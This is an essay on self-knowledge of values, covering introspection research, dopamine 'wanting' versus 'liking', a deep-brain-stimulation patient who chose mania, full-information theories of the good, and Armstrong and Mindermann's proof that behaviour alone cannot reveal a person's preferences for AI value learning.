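The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts the reliability of reports of present experience too. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), he describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He reflects and sincerely denies it, but thinks she may read his face better than he reads his own mind. He also asks readers to picture the front of their house and say how stable and detailed the image is, or whether its edges are as sharp as its centre. Many people find these questions surprisingly hard. Most people also think they see a wide area clearly, and are surprised by how close to the centre of their gaze a playing card must be before they can name it. Schwitzgebel concludes that we know the objects around us better than we know our experience of them.

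If Schwitzgebel is right, even reports of felt meaning are open to doubt. A man might say that his life feels meaningful because he believes it ought to, without noticing that he has felt flat for months. Some of these mistakes are easier to correct than others. People can correct their mistakes about the edges of their vision by introspecting more carefully, with a playing card to help. No similar test is available for whether Schwitzgebel is angry about the dishes. His wife relies on his expression, which could also mean that he is tired.

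### Learning to perceive one's own brain

Paul and Patricia Churchland drew a more hopeful conclusion from the weaknesses of introspection. They held that when we introspect, we classify our inner states using a theory we learned as children, whose terms include "belief", "desire" and "fear". This theory may be crude or partly false, and if so, our introspective reports will contain its errors. But people can learn a better theory, much as musicians learn to hear a particular chord and its notes where an untrained listener hears a pleasant or unsettled sound. In *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* (1985), Paul Churchland suggested that someone thoroughly trained in neuroscience could learn to recognise dopamine levels or patterns of activity in particular pathways just as directly.

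The proposal would use neuroscience to improve introspection, not replace it. But training can only teach people to notice differences they already respond to in some way. Musicians can learn to identify chords because different chords affect their hearing differently. Much of what happens in the brain may have no distinct effect on the processes behind introspection, in which case training could not help people notice it. Petitmengin's interviews suggest that people can get better at describing a recent choice, but the interviews used ordinary language and no neuroscience.

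Suppose the training worked and the engineer could tell at once that her excitement was the kind that fades within a month. She would understand her wants better, but she would still have to decide whether the charity was worth the sacrifice.

### The autocerebroscope

A music student can check her answer against the score. The nearest equivalent for someone learning to perceive her own brain would be a device that the philosopher Herbert Feigl imagined in *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958) and called an autocerebroscope. Its user would attend to a growing feeling of anger, or to a tune, while watching a greatly magnified picture of her own nerve currents on a screen. She could then learn which patterns go with which experiences.

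Scientists first have to work out what the patterns in the brain mean. If they label a pattern "anger" because it appears when people say they are angry, a brain-reading device has a calibration problem, because it relies on the reports it is supposed to check. Kurt Baier argued in 1962 that if the device shows anger and the user sincerely denies it, we would have to side with the user, because such a device is reliable only if it agrees with sincere reports. Richard Rorty replied in 1965 that this custom could change, and that people might come to trust the device over a report if it had a long enough record of success.

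The history of thermometers supports Rorty. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot and cold. Later they used thermometers to correct those feelings, for instance when the same water felt warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. They could do this because thermometers agreed with one another and helped explain when things would melt or boil. An autocerebroscope could earn trust in a similar way if its readings predicted what people later did, remembered and felt more accurately than their own reports did.

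In *People confabulate with high confidence*, Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) showed thirty people overlapping images of a face and a spiral while recording their brains' electrical activity from the scalp. The researchers first told participants which image to attend to, and trained a program to identify that image from the recordings. It was right 78% of the time. Participants then chose for themselves, and a screen showed them which image they had supposedly attended to. On a quarter of the trials, the researchers showed the opposite of the program's guess. When participants then reported which image they had attended to, their reports agreed with the program on 71% of trials where the feedback had matched its guess, but on only 57% where it had not.

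The feedback must have influenced the reports, because the program made its guesses before the feedback appeared. But on any single trial, a disagreement between the report and the program's guess could mean that the person had been misled or that the program was wrong, as it was on about a fifth of its practice trials. When people accepted false feedback, they were most confident if the recorded signal had been weak and variable. This is some reason to think that people rely on outside cues when a choice has left little trace.

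Rebouillat and colleagues calibrated their program by telling people what to attend to, rather than by relying on their reports. This assumes only that people mostly did as they were told, but it would not work for values. An experimenter can ask the engineer to look at a spiral for five seconds, but cannot ask her to value her career above her daughter for five seconds and record what happens. To find the pattern for valuing something, researchers would have to start with what people say they value or what they choose. They would also have to decide whether a passing wish, a craving or a commitment that someone has neglected for years counts as valuing, because brain signals of desire do not determine this.

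### Deciding what one values

The strongest reply to this approach draws on Evans and Moran. If they are right, I usually work out what I value by judging what is worthwhile, rather than by introspecting or consulting a scan, and my answer is authoritative because I am making up my mind. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Moran describes a patient whose analyst convinces her, on good evidence, that she feels betrayed by someone. When she considers what the person did, she cannot find any betrayal. She has learned a fact about herself much as she might learn it about a stranger, but she cannot sincerely say "he betrayed me". The engineer would be in the same position if a scan showed that she valued status above everything and she could see no reason to.

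Much of the choice blindness data fits this account well. A woman who finds that she apparently agreed with monitoring e-mail may think about crime and terrorism and see some merit in the monitoring. If so, she is reconsidering the question rather than inventing a memory. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) found that such shifts can last. In an article for Scientific American, the researchers reported effects up to a week later, and larger ones when people had argued for their supposed opinion. They suggest that people who think a view is already their own have no need to defend themselves against it and can consider its merits. People with extreme ratings noticed more reversals, as expected if they had already made up their minds and reached the same answer again.

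The account works less well for what participants said about the past. They were asked to explain an answer they had supposedly given a few minutes earlier, and thinking about terrorism cannot establish what that answer was. Their false belief about it also seems to have affected their judgement, since people whose answers had not been altered hardly changed their voting intentions. A record of their earlier brain activity could have corrected the mistake, but so could a photocopy of the form.

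More seriously, people who judged the same question twice within minutes could reach opposite conclusions without any new evidence about it. If what I value is whatever I conclude when I think about what is worthwhile, then a slip of paper can change what I value. A defender of Moran can answer that these people had not thought very hard, and that reasoning can be careless without being a kind of inward observation. That is fair, but it means that a person's authority over her values does not make her judgement good. A complete neuroscience might predict which prompt would lead her to which conclusion, but to know which conclusion was better, she would have to think about surveillance again, preferably without a prompt that could sway her.

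People do not always answer by considering the issue. About half of the Swedish voters who resisted the altered score cited their ideological identity or how they had voted before. Relying on these facts about themselves kept them steadier than reconsidering petrol taxes might have. Judging that something is worthwhile also differs from valuing it oneself. The engineer can agree that medieval history, cancer research and teaching children to swim are all worthwhile without being committed to any of them. Which worthwhile things she cares about is partly a fact about her, and a scan could surprise her about it. It might show that malaria hardly moves her, although she has sincerely judged for a year that it should. She could then give up the plan, or she could decide that the deaths matter whether or not they move her, and try to overcome her indifference.

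## Wanting, liking and a patient with two sets of preferences

The best evidence that brain science can teach people about their own desires comes from research on dopamine, a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. In the 1980s most neuroscientists thought dopamine produced pleasure. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, came to think that it makes animals pursue rewards without making the rewards any more pleasant. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recalls that he and his colleagues assumed that wanting and liking necessarily went together, as "two semantic sides of the same psychological coin", until experiments on rats changed their minds.

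### Measuring pleasure in a rat

A rat cannot say whether it enjoys sugar, and the amount it eats may only show how much it wants the sugar, so Berridge looked at rats' faces. Human babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats do much the same. Researchers run a solution through a tube into the rat's mouth, so the rat tastes it without having to do anything, and count its reactions on film.

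Robinson and Berridge (2024) report in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that researchers expected drugs that block dopamine to reduce rats' lip-licking at sugar, but the drugs made no difference. The researchers then used a toxin to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions involved in reward. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, yet they licked their lips at sugar as much as before. They could still learn to dislike a sweet taste, and a drug that acts on other brain chemicals made them like a sweet taste more.

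Raising dopamine had the opposite effect on pursuit and again hardly affected pleasure. Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, studied mice with only 10% of the usual amount of a protein that clears dopamine away, which left 70% more dopamine between their neurons. The mice learned to run to a sweet reward in fewer trials than ordinary mice, paused less on the way and were harder to distract, but they did not lick their lips more often than ordinary mice when they tasted sugar.

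Another experiment at Michigan tested both halves of the claim with one drug, amphetamine, which increases the dopamine between neurons. The researchers first taught rats that pressing one of two levers sometimes produced sugar pellets. Separately, they taught one group, over fifty repetitions, that a thirty-second light meant three pellets were coming. A control group saw the light and got the sugar at unrelated times. The researchers then injected amphetamine or plain salt solution into the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain, and gave the rats half an hour with the levers. Pressing now produced nothing, and the light came on five times regardless of what the rats did, so any extra presses during the light would show that the light had made them want sugar.

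When rats that had learned what the light meant were given amphetamine, the light raised their pressing of the sugar lever to nearly 400% of its level without the light. The light raised pressing much less after they were given salt solution. When the light was off, they pressed about as often after amphetamine as after salt solution. In the control group, the drug did not make the light more effective.

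The researchers then gave the same doses to eleven other rats and put a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine in their mouths. Someone who did not know the doses scored the films in slow motion. Amphetamine did not increase the signs of pleasure at any dose, and may have reduced them slightly. Morphine injected at a similar spot does increase them, so the method could have detected a rise. The groups were small (eight rats each in the lever test), but the result fits those from the mutant mice and the rats without dopamine.

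Robinson and Berridge use the term "incentive salience" for the pull that dopamine gives to a reward or to a sign of one. They also call it "wanting", in quotation marks to show that it can occur without conscious desire.

Some researchers doubt that faces are the right measure of pleasure. Rats drink in bursts of licks, and the bursts get shorter when a sugar solution is diluted. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* (2024) points out that a drug that blocks one kind of dopamine receptor also shortens them, as if the drink had become less pleasant. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (2015) argues that licking depends on motivation as well as pleasure, because a rat has to approach a drink and choose to swallow it, whereas the facial test requires no approach. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes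 that faces track pleasure, and rats can't report what they feel.

People can report what they want and what they like. Parkinson's disease kills neurons that produce dopamine, and Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which patients who seemed apathetic about rewards still gave sugar and milkshakes normal ratings. Suppressing dopamine in volunteers reduced how much they said they wanted rewards, but not how much they said they liked them. So the discovery that wanting and liking are distinct relied a good deal on ordinary reports of present feelings.

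### Gambling on Parkinson's medication

Many Parkinson's patients take levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Without medication, they are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. On medication, some develop strong new urges to gamble, shop, eat or look for sex. In 2005 M. Leann Dodd and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic described eleven patients who had become pathological gamblers while taking an agonist. In seven of them the gambling began within three months of starting the drug or reaching the full dose. The other four had taken it for longer and stopped gambling after they came off it.

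Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) measured how common such problems are among 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. They found problem gambling in 5.0%, and at least one compulsive behaviour (gambling, buying, sex or binge eating) in 13.6%. At least one of these behaviours was present in 17.1% of patients taking an agonist and 6.9% of the others. Robinson and Berridge say that up to 45% of patients on agonists may experience strong new urges, but this includes urges of all kinds, many of which never become an addiction. On either figure most patients are unaffected, so the drugs' effect must depend on some vulnerability that varies from person to person.

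Some patients crave levodopa itself. They take far more than their doctors prescribe and may visit several neurologists to get it. According to Robinson and Berridge, these patients do not necessarily like the drug more than other patients do. The more dopamine a dose released in their brains, the more compulsively they said they wanted the drug, but dopamine release was not linked to how much they liked it.

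Robinson and Berridge think addictive drugs cause a similar change in vulnerable people, by making their dopamine systems react more and more strongly to signs of the drug. The stronger reaction can last for years after someone stops taking the drug, long after withdrawal symptoms have gone. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol problem increasingly wanted alcohol, but their liking for it stayed high and steady, so the growth in their desire did not come from growing enjoyment.

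People can also be entirely unaware of their own "wanting". In one experiment, regular cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Like the people who didn't notice the swapped photographs, they were wrong about their own recent choices, but in this experiment nobody had deceived them about what they chose.

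An experiment on rats suggests that wanting can separate completely from liking. Researchers used light to stimulate the amygdala, a part of the brain, whenever the rats met a rod that gave them a mild but painful shock. Normal rats avoid such a rod after one or two shocks, but the stimulated rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it.

### What people get wrong about their desires

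Most of us learn to want what we have enjoyed, but the strength of an urge also depends on reminders, stress, hunger and sometimes medication. A strong urge is therefore weak evidence that someone will enjoy a thing, and weaker evidence still that the person approves of it. People generally suppose, often correctly, that they want things because they enjoy them or think them worth having. A patient who thinks about the casino all day may therefore conclude that he loves gambling. He probably wouldn't discover the mistake by introspection, because he would notice only a strong desire to go. A neurologist who noticed that the desire began with a higher dose of his medication could easily correct him.

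Long before anyone had heard of dopamine, people knew from experiences such as heavy smoking that they could crave something without enjoying it. The research explains why this happens and gives some ability to predict when it will. It also gives the patient a sound argument for discounting his urge to gamble, because if a pill would have produced the same urge whether or not gambling was any good, the urge is not evidence about whether gambling is worthwhile. This argument depends on a standard of evidence that few people would reject.

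The engineer could make a similar mistake if she looked at the charity's vacancies every night and took this as a sign that she would love the work. A scan might correct her, but that would not mean she should stay. The economist George Loewenstein found that mountaineers' accounts of their climbs describe mostly cold, fear and exhaustion, yet the climbers go back and many are glad they do. They want to climb more than they like climbing, and it is not obvious that this is a mistake. Robinson and Berridge think addiction differs from ordinary desire because a compulsion "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". Other theorists argue that people with addictions choose much as everyone else does. Measurements of dopamine can show that a choice has changed, but calling the change a distortion requires some idea of how the choice ought to go. When a gambler has lost his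 house and wants to stop, everyone, including the gambler, agrees that he should.

### The patient who chose mania

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a harder case, a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years earlier, surgeons had implanted electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small brain structure that helps to control movement. The electrodes delivered electrical pulses to relieve symptoms such as stiffness and tremor, a treatment called deep brain stimulation. The stimulation allowed him to move acceptably well but also made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help.

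When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood, insight and judgement returned to normal. But his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. The doctors found no intermediate setting that would let him both move and think clearly. A later account, *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017), describes the choice as one between lower and higher settings rather than off and on. The gap between a setting too weak for his movement and one too strong for his judgement had narrowed as the disease progressed.

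That left two options. He could live in a nursing home, severely disabled but mentally well, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself. The doctors judged him competent to make the decision while the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose the stimulation and the ward. Because he would be incompetent once the stimulation resumed, they had him legally committed to the regional psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

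The doctors' reasoning rested on competence, the ability to understand a medical decision and make it for oneself. Leentjens and his 2017 co-authors state the general principle that a doctor should follow a competent patient's wishes even against the doctor's own advice. The patient was competent only when lucid, so he had to make the decision in that state. This gave the doctors a workable answer, but they noted that the prevailing ethical views on competence did not account for a treatment that can remove it.

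Philosophers disagree about what the patient was doing. Walter Glannon sees a paradox of autonomy, in which a man autonomously chooses to lose his capacity to choose. Felicitas Kraemer suggests that he may have felt authentic when stimulated and alienated from himself when not, and argues that respecting a patient's autonomy can conflict with respecting the patient's authenticity. *Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014) rejects her separation of the two. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that Kraemer's reading is speculation without testimony from the patient, who may just have wanted to walk.

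A test of competence works here because the patient passed it in only one state. Meier and DSa (2025), in *On Off Discrepancies in medical decision making*, point out that treatments such as brain stimulation and psychotropic drugs may remove a patient's capacity to decide, but may also influence a patient who keeps it. Suppose the Dutch patient's mania had been milder. With stimulation he might have understood every fact about his situation and cared much less about his debts than he did without it. He would then have been competent in both states, and doctors could not have used a test of competence to choose between his two answers.

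### What a fully informed patient would want

The naturalist proposal, which appeals to what people would want if they were fully informed, is meant to settle such conflicts with facts alone. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings all the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right times. Someone who has feared dogs since a single bite in childhood might lose the fear this way. For Brandt, a good thing is one that is rational to desire.

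Peter Railton offered a more careful version in *Facts and Values* (1986). He held that a person's good is what he "would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he considered his situation with full information and no mistakes. His theory can be set out like this:

> Something is good for a person, A, if and only if A-plus would want A to want or pursue it in A's actual situation. A-plus is A with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances, and with no errors in his thinking or choice of means.

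Railton imagined a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him, although he has no desire for them.

The two versions can differ over the Parkinson's gambler. His urge comes from a drug's effect on his dopamine system, so it might survive any amount of vivid information about his losses, and it would then be rational by Brandt's test. Railton's version depends on whether the informed gambler would want himself to have the urge. Presumably he would not, since it has cost him his savings and brings him little pleasure.

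When lucid, the Dutch patient was already better informed than most people who face such a decision, because he had lived in both conditions. To turn him into A-plus, we would have to tell him things he could not know, such as how long he would live and what his third year on the ward would be like. He might still choose the ward, or he might change his mind. On Railton's theory, whichever option A-plus wanted for him would be the better one, and a complete neuroscience could in principle predict which option that would be.

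We can also start with the patient when manic. Full information would remove many of his mistakes, including his belief in his own greatness, but mania may also change what a person cares about. Even with every fact correct, he might still value excitement and movement and care little about the people he owed money. The informed manic man and the informed lucid one might agree about the stimulation but disagree about how to live with it. Or the lucid one might want the voltage turned down after reading the forecast, while the manic one wanted it left alone. Railton's definition requires a single A-plus, and what A-plus wants depends on facts about A's constitution. These facts change slowly in most people, but in this patient they changed with the setting of a device.

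Brandt could reply that he specified that cognitive psychotherapy must not use artificially induced feelings, which seems to disqualify the stimulated state. But this rule would also disqualify the judgement of a woman whose antidepressants have lifted her out of despair and let her care about her children again, and most people would trust her judgement more with the drug than without it. A mood therefore does not lose its authority just because it is artificially induced, and a rule that excluded only the bad artificial moods would depend on a judgement about which moods are bad.

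### Sobel's and Rosati's objections

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asks how anyone could become fully informed. To compare the lives open to A, A-plus must know what each is like from the inside, and descriptions may not be enough. If he lives them one after another, the earlier lives will affect how he experiences the later ones, so he could never learn what a sheltered life is like for someone who has known no other. Sobel considers having A-plus forget each life before starting the next and then recover all the memories at once, but he doubts that anyone could take in so many conflicting points of view and still have a stable one from which to compare them.

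The Dutch patient had tried the first method, with two lives instead of thousands, but he may still have had trouble comparing them. A calm person can remember having felt marvellous without feeling that way again, and someone in a mania can remember lying helpless in bed without it seeming to matter any more.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati questions A-plus's authority over A. To absorb all this information, A-plus would need powers of memory and imagination far beyond A's, and the experience would probably change his character as well. A could then reasonably ask why this stranger's wishes should determine what is good for him. A-plus's greater knowledge does not fully answer that question, because A wants to know whether the changes that produced A-plus preserved what matters about being A.

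A defender can answer Sobel by requiring less information. People seldom have to compare every possible life, and someone who has worked in both a hospital and a school can say which suited her without experiencing every other kind of life. The defender can ignore information that would not change her preference. Railton's version also helps, because A-plus need not want A's life for himself and only has to want things on A's behalf, as a good adviser does.

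Sobel himself later suggested why informed desires should count. When we want something, we want it as it really is, and accurate information helps us want the thing itself and not a fantasy of it. I find this persuasive for Lonnie, who is unlikely to ask what authority the information has when he learns what milk would do to him.

 

These replies successfully defend the theory for many ordinary decisions, and perhaps for the engineer's. They help less with the Dutch patient, because his two states differed in mood as well as in knowledge. The two versions of him might still disagree if they had the same facts, and an adviser who wants things on his behalf would have to start from one version's concerns.

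### Whether the brain could show which state has authority

A complete neuroscience could show how well the patient understood and weighed information in each of the two states, and which of his concerns dated from before his illness. It could also show whether his manic spending gave him any pleasure or was driven by "wanting" without "liking". If the spending gave him no pleasure and he had always regretted it afterwards, few people would give his manic wishes much weight.

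Someone must decide which of these findings gives a set of preferences authority before reaching a verdict. Clear understanding is an obvious candidate, and scientists could measure it precisely. But the law has to set how much understanding is enough, and the patient might have enough in both states.

Another view is that the state that better fits the patient's long-standing values and earlier life should prevail. But Leentjens and his co-authors noted in 2017 that brain stimulation can change what they call narrative identity, which includes a person's values, self-understanding and social roles. An illness such as obsessive-compulsive disorder may already have shaped that identity for the worse, they add, so changing it could be a benefit of the treatment. They propose asking whether patients experience the change as disruptive or liberating. This is sensible when patients give the same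 answer in every state, but a manic patient may well feel liberated by a change that appals him when he is lucid.

*Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review from October 2025, defines autonomy partly by whether people identify with their desires, provided that the identification does not result mainly from something alienating. A manic man may identify with his desires wholeheartedly. The proviso therefore has to do the work, and a brain scan could apply it only after someone had said which influences count as alienating. (Similar questions arise about drugs that make life feel meaningful, which bear on the dispute between Paul Thagard and Iddo Landau.)

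The naturalist's most promising answer is to look for agreement between the two states. The manic patient, if informed, might accept that the lucid one should decide, much as people who have been drinking hand over their car keys. Neuroscience could establish whether he would, and a decision he accepted in both states would be hard to fault. If he refused, someone would have to decide whether to count the refusal as a preference or dismiss it as a symptom. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns the formal version of this problem, for an observer who has only behaviour to go on. An observer with a perfect scan would know exactly what caused the refusal, but would still need a standard for telling a symptom from a preference.

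Patients might supply the standard themselves. Richter suggests that before treatment they could leave instructions to be used if they later fall into an untreatable manic state. The engineer's contract with her future self would be similar if she promised her savings to the charity now, in case her enthusiasm faded. But Richter would not let such instructions decide every case. If the device changed only a patient's personality, Richter thinks removing it against the patient's present wishes would be too intrusive, even if the patient had asked for this beforehand.

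## Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour does not fix values

Many programmers who want an AI system to serve people use inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out people's values from their behaviour. These methods usually assume that people choose well, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, and a program that ignores these mistakes will treat them as preferences. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that an observer cannot work out both a person's values and their mistakes from behaviour alone, however much of it the observer sees.

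### Policies, planners and rewards

A policy, π, lists what an agent would do in every possible situation. A reward function, R, represents what the agent values by giving each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents how the agent turns values into actions, including all its skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias. A planner and a reward function fit the agent if p(R) = π.

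Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who knows the agent's whole policy. The observer can therefore predict everything the agent would do, and would learn nothing more by watching it. Because speech is behaviour, the policy also includes every answer the agent would give to the question "What do you want?"

Suppose a café offers Ruth tea or coffee every morning, and she always takes tea. At least three pairs fit:

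| What Ruth prefers | R(tea) | R(coffee) | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 1 | 0 | picks the higher number | tea |
| Coffee | −1 | 0 | reliably errs and picks the lower number | tea |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | takes tea from habit, whatever the numbers | tea |

The habit would produce the same behaviour with any other numbers in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann need only this fact to prove their general theorem, and they call the proof trivial. For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the policy anyway.

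The differences between the pairs matter to anyone who wants to help Ruth. If a friend brings her tea, it is worth 1, −1 or 0 to her, depending on which row is true. If the friend knows only that each drink is worth between −1 and 1 to Ruth, the worst possible mistake is to bring a drink worth −1 when the other was worth 1, a loss of 2. The friend can limit the expected loss to 1 by tossing a coin, but no method guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that if a helper knows nothing about the reward function, then whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half of the worst possible.

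The second row, in which Ruth prefers coffee, fits her behaviour even if she praises tea to her friends and sends coffee back, because a planner that errs reliably enough would produce all of that too. Most people would still dismiss the row as absurd, since they would expect someone who preferred coffee to choose it sometimes, or at least complain. That expectation comes from what we already know about people, not from Ruth's behaviour.

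### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. For Occam's razor to identify a person's values, the true account of their values and mistakes would have to be the shortest.

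A real person's policy is much more complicated than Ruth's, but versions of her three rows still fit it. In the first, the person values nothing and has a planner that simply follows the policy. In the second, the person gives the value 1 to whatever the policy prescribes and 0 to everything else, and always takes the action with the highest number. In the third, those values are reversed and the person always takes the action with the lowest number. Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs of planner and values degenerate. We learn nothing from such a pair about what the person wants, only what the person does.

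Degenerate pairs are also cheap to describe. Take any pair that fits the person, including the true one. Running its planner on its reward function gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into a degenerate pair. If those extra lines have length c at most, then:

> K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c, for every pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour.

In words, no account that fits the person's behaviour can be simpler than a degenerate one by more than c. This margin does not grow with the complexity of the person, so for a human being it is relatively tiny. A similar bound holds for reversed values:

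> The difference between K(−p, −R) and K(p, R) is at most c.

Here −R reverses every value in R, and −p is a planner that reverses whatever values it receives and then acts on them as p would. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same. For any sensible account of what the engineer wants, there is another, about equally simple, in which she wants the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true account is much more complex than the degenerate ones, but neither bound shows this. They point out that a sensible account of a person has to describe every bias precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices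 are irrational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a sensible account contains a great deal of information that is not in the behaviour.

This conjecture is open to doubt. Behaviour is complicated too, and if the brain produces it by combining wants with ways of satisfying them, the shortest program for the behaviour might do the same. A degenerate pair would then need that program plus a few extra lines, so an observer who chose the shortest account would choose the true one. But that choice would depend on a difference of a few lines, which could disappear in another programming language, and the true account would be hardly any shorter than its reversal.

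### Looking inside the agent

The proof concerns behaviour, whereas a complete neuroscience would also describe the process that produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which knowing that process helps. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that loses only if he has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to the winner. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may be attracted to Bob and expect to lose, hoping to flatter him.

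The two versions of Alice make the same move but run different programs. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is more than half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is less than half. Anyone who could read the program would know which version was playing, so the impossibility proof does not apply to such an observer.

This works only if the observer can tell which part of the program stands for the chance of winning. A programmer would probably have labelled that part, but nobody has labelled the parts of a brain. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers its behaviour, white-box knowledge also covers its internal workings, and "structured" white-box knowledge adds what each part means, such as "belief" or "preference". He argues that white-box knowledge does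 not determine the labels. Someone could swap "belief" and "preference" on a diagram without changing any arrows. Someone could also shrink both to relays and label everything else "action selector", as with Ruth's habit. Jonas and Kording had white-box knowledge of their chip and could not work out what its parts were for.

To assign the labels, one needs further premises, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, express the need for them as an inequality:

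> H(R, p) > H(π)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Many pairs lead to the same policy, so someone who learns the policy remains uncertain about the pair. For example, if Ruth's three rows were equally likely, an observer who knew she always took tea would still be about 1.6 bits short of knowing which row was correct. The inequality, like the earlier proof, concerns behaviour. Whether knowing the circuits would leave a similar gap depends on what sort of assumption is missing.

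Gorman and Armstrong give very different kinds of examples. One is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry. This is a fact about people that a neuroscientist could test. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. A scan might show whether the engineer ranks her own values this way, but someone would still have to decide that her ranking should settle the matter when her tastes conflict with her moral values. Gorman and Armstrong also suggest that one might idealise people's preferences by removing unconscious prejudices and fears, which requires a view about which fears a person would be better off without.

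Gorman and Armstrong's simulation of a video website shows how much can depend on whether a trait is labelled a preference or an irrationality. Each simulated user has five "preferences", for things like genre and storyline, and five "irrationalities", such as a weakness for cliffhangers. Both affect the chance that the user finishes a video in the same way, so swapping the labels would not change any prediction. But Gorman and Armstrong count a video as good for the user only if it matches the preferences. On their scale, where 0 is the value of doing something else, a system that knew everything about the users and chose the videos they were most likely to finish gave them about −2.4. A system that chose by their preferences gave them about 3. A user who loves cliffhangers might reasonably object to these scores, and more data about what he watches could not settle the disagreement.

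### How far shared psychology narrows the options

A neuroscientist could fairly reply that nobody would label Ruth's brain backwards. Suppose the same circuit responds to tea, makes her smile when she drinks it, helps her remember where to buy it and makes her miss it when she runs out. Anyone who claimed that this circuit registers dislike would also have to reinterpret the smiling, the remembering and the missing, and it would then be unclear what "dislike" meant. A preference is, roughly, a state that plays this kind of role in a person's life, and a complete neuroscience could find out which states play it.

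Armstrong accepts much of this. He suggests adding requirements, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, until only something that is clearly a preference can meet them all. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he calls the general problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because people already interpret one another in similar ways. They mostly agree about who is angry, for instance, and that being drunk makes people less rational. Researchers could copy these shared assumptions instead of deriving them from first principles.

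Armstrong also proposes that neuroscientists look for "proto-preferences", his term for imagined situations, real or hypothetical, in which a person marks some outcomes as better or worse. He would build up a person's preferences from these. One commenter objected that people also imagine other people's points of view. When the engineer pictures her father hearing that she has resigned, her brain may mark the news as bad for him, and neuroscientists should not count that as her own wish to stay. With a complete neuroscience, they could presumably separate the two in most cases by tracing which marks guide her own choices. This might be harder if she had absorbed her father's disapproval so thoroughly that it guided her choices too.

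The neuroscientist's reply succeeds for Ruth and for most everyday preferences. It needs a premise about what people mean by "preference", which is not a brain measurement, but biologists need a similar premise to call the heart a pump. Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of Hume's is-ought problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison seems odd here, because what Ruth prefers is a fact about her, whether or not tea is worth preferring.

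The comparison fits much better when someone calls a desire a bias. For the Parkinson's patient who gambles, the urge to go to the casino and the wish to stop both function as preferences. An observer needs a standard for how the patient ought to choose in order to label the wish a value and the urge an error in his planner.

Better prediction would not supply that standard. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we treat things as having beliefs and desires because this lets us predict what they will do. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong notes that he instead wants to learn people's preferences in order to satisfy them. A perfect simulation could predict the gambler's every visit to the casino without describing any of his desires as his real one.

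### Where the missing assumptions might come from

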